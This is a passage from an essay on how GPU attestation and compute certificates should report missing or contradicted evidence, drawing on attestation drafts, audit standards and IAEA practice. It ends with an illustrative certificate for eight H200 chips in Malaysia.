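Two drafts from May 2026 deal with the verifier's conclusions. Both are working documents that may still change. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, define four tiers:

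- *Affirming* means that the verifier vouches for the property in question.
- *Warning* covers cases such as genuine hardware with known security holes.
- *Contraindicated* means that the verifier considers the device untrustworthy in this respect.
- *None* means that the verifier asserts nothing, for instance because the evidence was insufficient, because it couldn't interpret part of it, or because its own software failed.

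All of these except "warning" match the three verdicts. In a compute certificate, a warning would fit better among the assumptions. For example, the certificate could state that the chip's signature supports its identity, provided nobody has used the known vulnerability to steal the key.

Voit and colleagues also tell the relying party to treat insufficient evidence as if the verifier had made no claim. If trust depends on a continuous connection and a restart breaks it, the relying party should clear all earlier claims. Clearing them makes sense when deciding whether to trust a device now, but a certificate about last month should keep them, because a power cut on the 7th doesn't change what the regulator learned on the 6th. The draft has no mechanism to make confidence expire when a device stays silent.

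The draft has eight categories, including the device's identity, its hardware and the software it has loaded. None covers location, the amount of use or the absence of other activity. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) proposes fields for location, from the country down to a position in a rack. Richardson points out that jamming a location system can prevent new results but doesn't invalidate earlier ones.

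The fields suit an inspector better than a landmark, because a landmark's circle can cover more than one country. An inspector who has visited the building can fill in every field, but in the March version, the appendix meant to explain how inspectors report their findings contains only the word "Hello."

The other May draft shows how an overall status can hide missing checks. In *EAT Attestation Results*, Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026) turn the tiers into a message format with an overall status for each part of a device. In one example, the verifier has appraised the identity, hardware and software of the first part but only the identity of the second. Both get the overall status "affirming", so a program that reads only that status would treat them alike. Fossati and colleagues explain that a missing category may not apply, or that the verifier may lack information, and they leave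 it to the relying party to complete the appraisal. The relying party can even ask for the breakdown to be dropped, though Fossati and colleagues advise against it.

Another of their examples contains a small slip. The machine-readable result has no entry for the device's configuration, which under the rules of both drafts means that the verifier makes no claim about it, but the explanation underneath lists a warning about known vulnerabilities in the configuration. A busy export official can also read a finding into a missing entry, as the draft's own editors did here.

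The format has fields for a nonce, an issue date, an optional expiry date and the verifier's policy, but no standard field for unanswered challenges or the longest gap. Each message covers evidence that arrived. The format allows extensions, so the regulator could use one to add the number of unanswered challenges and the length of the longest gap.

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes tying records of what an AI agent did to evidence about the computer it ran on. He gives the computer one of three plainer verdicts: attested, contested or expired. "Contested" requires a mismatch, which he describes as "not absence of evidence, but evidence of a discrepancy". He is right to distinguish the two, but none of his verdicts covers a computer that never responds. He recognises that the "none" tier is neither a pass nor a fail, yet gives it no verdict of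 its own.

A host that tries to pass off January's evidence in March would get the same label, "expired", as one whose certificate lapsed overnight. In a test on an emulated security chip, Sokolov replayed an old signed report in response to a new nonce, and the verifier classed it as expired. A three-verdict certificate would give both hosts "no evidence" about March, but the log should record that somebody answered a new challenge with an old report.

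### What auditors write when the books are missing

Financial auditors have a longer history of reporting on people who control the evidence. International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) sets out what they write when they can't give a company's accounts a clean opinion. The wording depends on whether they found an error or lacked evidence, and on whether the actual or possible effects are "pervasive", which roughly means that they extend beyond a few items or affect a large part of the accounts.

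| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who disclaims an opinion states that there wasn't enough evidence to form one. A disclaimer doesn't accuse anyone, since the evidence can be missing because of a fire in the archive or because a manager obstructed the audit. If managers restrict the evidence, the auditor first asks them to lift the restriction, then raises it with the people who oversee them and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If those steps fail and the possible effects of the missing evidence are pervasive, the auditor resigns if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

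Whether a gap is pervasive depends on the claim being certified. The three runs of missed answers leave long gaps covering 256 of the month's 5,760 chip-hours, or 4.4%. For a claim about the amount of use, the missing portion is limited and its size is known, but a single 15-hour gap could be pervasive for a claim that rests on a secret key in the chip, because the operator might have copied the key during that time.

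Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also may not give a clean opinion on individual items in the same report, because it would contradict the disclaimer. A compute certificate needs a verdict for each claim, since the customer and the regulator care about different claims. It should therefore have no overall verdict, and certainly no "affirming" at the top.

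The comparison with a financial audit fails in two respects. First, many companies need an audit to satisfy the law or their lenders, so a disclaimer hurts them, whereas a data-centre operator may have no such need. Second, other parties keep records of a company's transactions. If its invoices burn, the auditor can write to its bank and its customers. A calculation on a GPU has no counterparty, so there may be no outside record to check unless somebody installed a meter or a network tap beforehand.

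### What nuclear inspectors write when the cameras are gone

Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of what happened to an item, kept with seals, cameras and repeated visits. In its May 2025 quarterly report on Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stated that it had lost this continuity for the production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Iran had stopped applying the relevant monitoring measures in 2021 and had the agency's surveillance equipment removed in 2022.

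The agency didn't conclude that Iran had built secret centrifuges in the meantime, and the same report still gave figures for Iran's enriched uranium. A compute certificate can follow this example. It can state what the verifier can no longer observe, since when, and whether later evidence can repair the loss, without changing the other verdicts.

However, uranium is easier to account for after a gap in monitoring than computing is. Inspectors who regain access can weigh the material and compare it with the earlier total. After a gap in Malaysia, the regulator can count the chips and check their fingerprints, but it can't count the calculations they did. The centrifuges are a closer parallel, since inspectors can't easily reconstruct how many a country made during the gap. Even so, a stolen centrifuge would be missing from the hall, while an operator can copy a trained model to a disk without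 removing the original.

The IAEA also has legal rights and a permanent staff of inspectors, so it can start a follow-up process when it reports that it has lost continuity. There may be no such process for a rented server's certificate.

### Two examples of real wording

Alpay and Alpay end their abstract by claiming that their method checks which GPU a tenant has rented, what class it belongs to and roughly where it is, without special access or a key from the chipmaker. Later in the paper, they restrict this claim to cooperative hosts, write that the guarantee "is not tamper-proof", and leave telling apart two chips of the same model to earlier research. They state these limits candidly, but not in the abstract, which is all that many readers will see.

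The abstract also reports 100% accuracy in separating "distinct Blackwell dies". A reader could easily take this to mean two copies of the same chip, when it refers to two different products. A more careful ending might be:

*If the host runs the probe unaltered and returns the true timings, these measurements can tell three generations of data-centre GPU apart. They can also place whatever answers at the machine's address within 79 to 3,168 km of a landmark, depending on the landmarks. The tests did not include two GPUs of the same model.*

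This is longer and less exciting, but a regulator who read it would know at once not to rely on the method against a hostile operator.

NVIDIA makes bolder claims. It introduces its attestation tools under the heading "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure" and promises "independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". It then claims, more specifically, that attestation proves cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. That is valuable, but it doesn't justify absolute trust, because a genuine H200 with authentic firmware would still be operating as its owner intended if the owner used it to train a forbidden model.

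"Independent" also needs a qualification. The check can be independent of the operator, but it relies on services that NVIDIA runs, for chips that NVIDIA makes. NVIDIA's overview names no attacker and no excluded attacks. According to Monfared and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential computing leaves physical and side-channel attacks out of scope. That exclusion matters more than anything in the heading to a regulator whose suspect owns the server. A better heading would be "Check that your GPU is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware".

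### A certificate for the server in Malaysia

The certificate below is illustrative. Every hour, the regulator sends each of the eight H200s a new seed for the race fingerprint described earlier, and each chip runs the race twice. At the same time, the regulator's landmark in Kuala Lumpur times a reply from the server's internet address. A challenge counts as answered only if all eight fingerprints and the timed reply arrive before the deadline.

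| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Devices | Eight H200s, listed by enrolment record |
| Period | 30 days, from 1 September, 00:00, to 30 September, 24:00 |
| Challenges sent | 720, one an hour, all logged before sending |
| Challenges answered | 691 |
| Challenges missed | 14 in a row from 6 September, 19:00; 9 from 15 September, 01:00; 6 from 24 September, 22:00 |
| Longest gap | About 15 hours, from 6 September, 18:00, to 7 September, 09:00 |
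| Cause of the misses | Not established. The operator reports a power failure for the first run and gives no reason for the others |
| Evidence from outside the machine | None, apart from the landmark's timings |
| Assumptions | The enrolment records are correct. Nobody can predict or simulate an enrolled chip. Fingerprints survive restarts and temperature changes. The matching rule rejects chips that nobody has enrolled |

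| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the eight enrolled chips produced the answers | Supported for the 691 answers | The fingerprints matched |
| Class: these chips are H200s | Supported for the same answers | An inspector recorded the model at enrolment |
| Address: something at the server's internet address was within 118 km of the landmark | Supported for the same answers | Every reply arrived within 0.79 milliseconds |
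| Place: the chips were in the licensed building | No evidence | The timed reply didn't depend on the chips |
| Continuity: the chips stayed in the server, untouched, all month | No evidence | Three long gaps, and about an hour between most other answers |
| Answers: every challenge received a valid answer in time | Contradicted | The regulator's log has 29 blanks |
| Absence: the chips did only the declared work | No evidence | The probe doesn't test this |

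The radius of 118 km allows for a microwave link.

The "Supported" entry in the first row depends heavily on the still unproven assumptions about fingerprints. Even with an honest host, some fingerprints may not match. Tee and Happel's results are consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, or about 83 of the 5,528 pairs of runs (691 × 8) in the month's answers. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance how many mismatches it will tolerate, and it has to log every repeat.

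Enrolment for one month would take about 4.6 hours per chip, at eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each of 720 seeds. The probe would then occupy each chip for about 67 minutes of the month. Because it would not be running for the other 719 hours or so, the last row would read "no evidence" even if the operator had answered every challenge.

The next table starts from such a perfect month, with 720 answers, and shows how each of the host's three acts would change the verdicts for the affected hours.

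| Claim | Cutting the power | Refusing the probe | Blocking the landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Supported → no evidence | Supported → no evidence | No change |
| Class | Supported → no evidence | Supported → no evidence | No change |
| Address | Supported → no evidence | No change | Supported → no evidence |
| Place | No evidence anyway | No evidence anyway | No evidence anyway |
| Continuity | No evidence anyway | No evidence anyway | No evidence anyway |
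| Answers | Supported → contradicted | Supported → contradicted | Supported → contradicted |
| Absence | No evidence anyway | No evidence anyway | No evidence anyway |

The entry for the address after a power cut has an exception, because a router with its own power supply could keep replying while the server was off. "Blocking the landmark" means blocking only the landmark's traffic. An operator who cut the whole connection would lose the fingerprints too.

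None of the three acts produces evidence that the chips moved or did forbidden work. Each removes support for claims about the hours it affects, and contradicts only the claim about answering. The regulator and the foreign governments care most about the claims of place, continuity and absence, which stay at "no evidence" even if the operator does nothing. To change these verdicts, the verifier needs the seals, cameras, network taps and inspectors described in the previous section.

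### Would anybody want such a certificate?

An operator might reasonably ask why it should pay for a document in which three of seven rows are marked "no evidence" and a fourth "contradicted", when a competing certifier could offer a green tick.

The certificate is still useful for making decisions. The customer mainly wants to know whether it got the H200s it pays for, and it has evidence of that at 691 known times. The regulator knows to ask for the building's electricity records for the night of 6 September and has no reason to ask about the 10th in particular. A green tick would have given neither of them any information about the 15 hours.

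Readers may stop noticing the caveats if every certificate for every server has "no evidence" in the same three rows. It would help to print the method's permanent limits once, separately from what went wrong in a particular month.

The danger to innocent operators is harder to address. An honest data centre with an unreliable electricity supply will have long gaps in its answers, while a dishonest operator with good generators can answer all 720 challenges and still use the chips for forbidden work in between. Ranking the two by missed answers would make the honest one look worse.

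The certificate can reduce this harm by recording the cause of a gap in a separate entry and letting the operator add outside evidence, such as a report from the electricity company or a reading from a sealed meter. RFC 9334 also helps by separating the appraisal of evidence from decisions about how to act on it, so the verifier doesn't have to decide whether anybody deserves a penalty.

A government that wants to treat every gap in the evidence as proof of guilt can do so whatever the certificate contains. But if the certificate has a separate verdict for missing evidence, as well as "pass" and "fail", the operator can at least use it to show that nobody found a violation.
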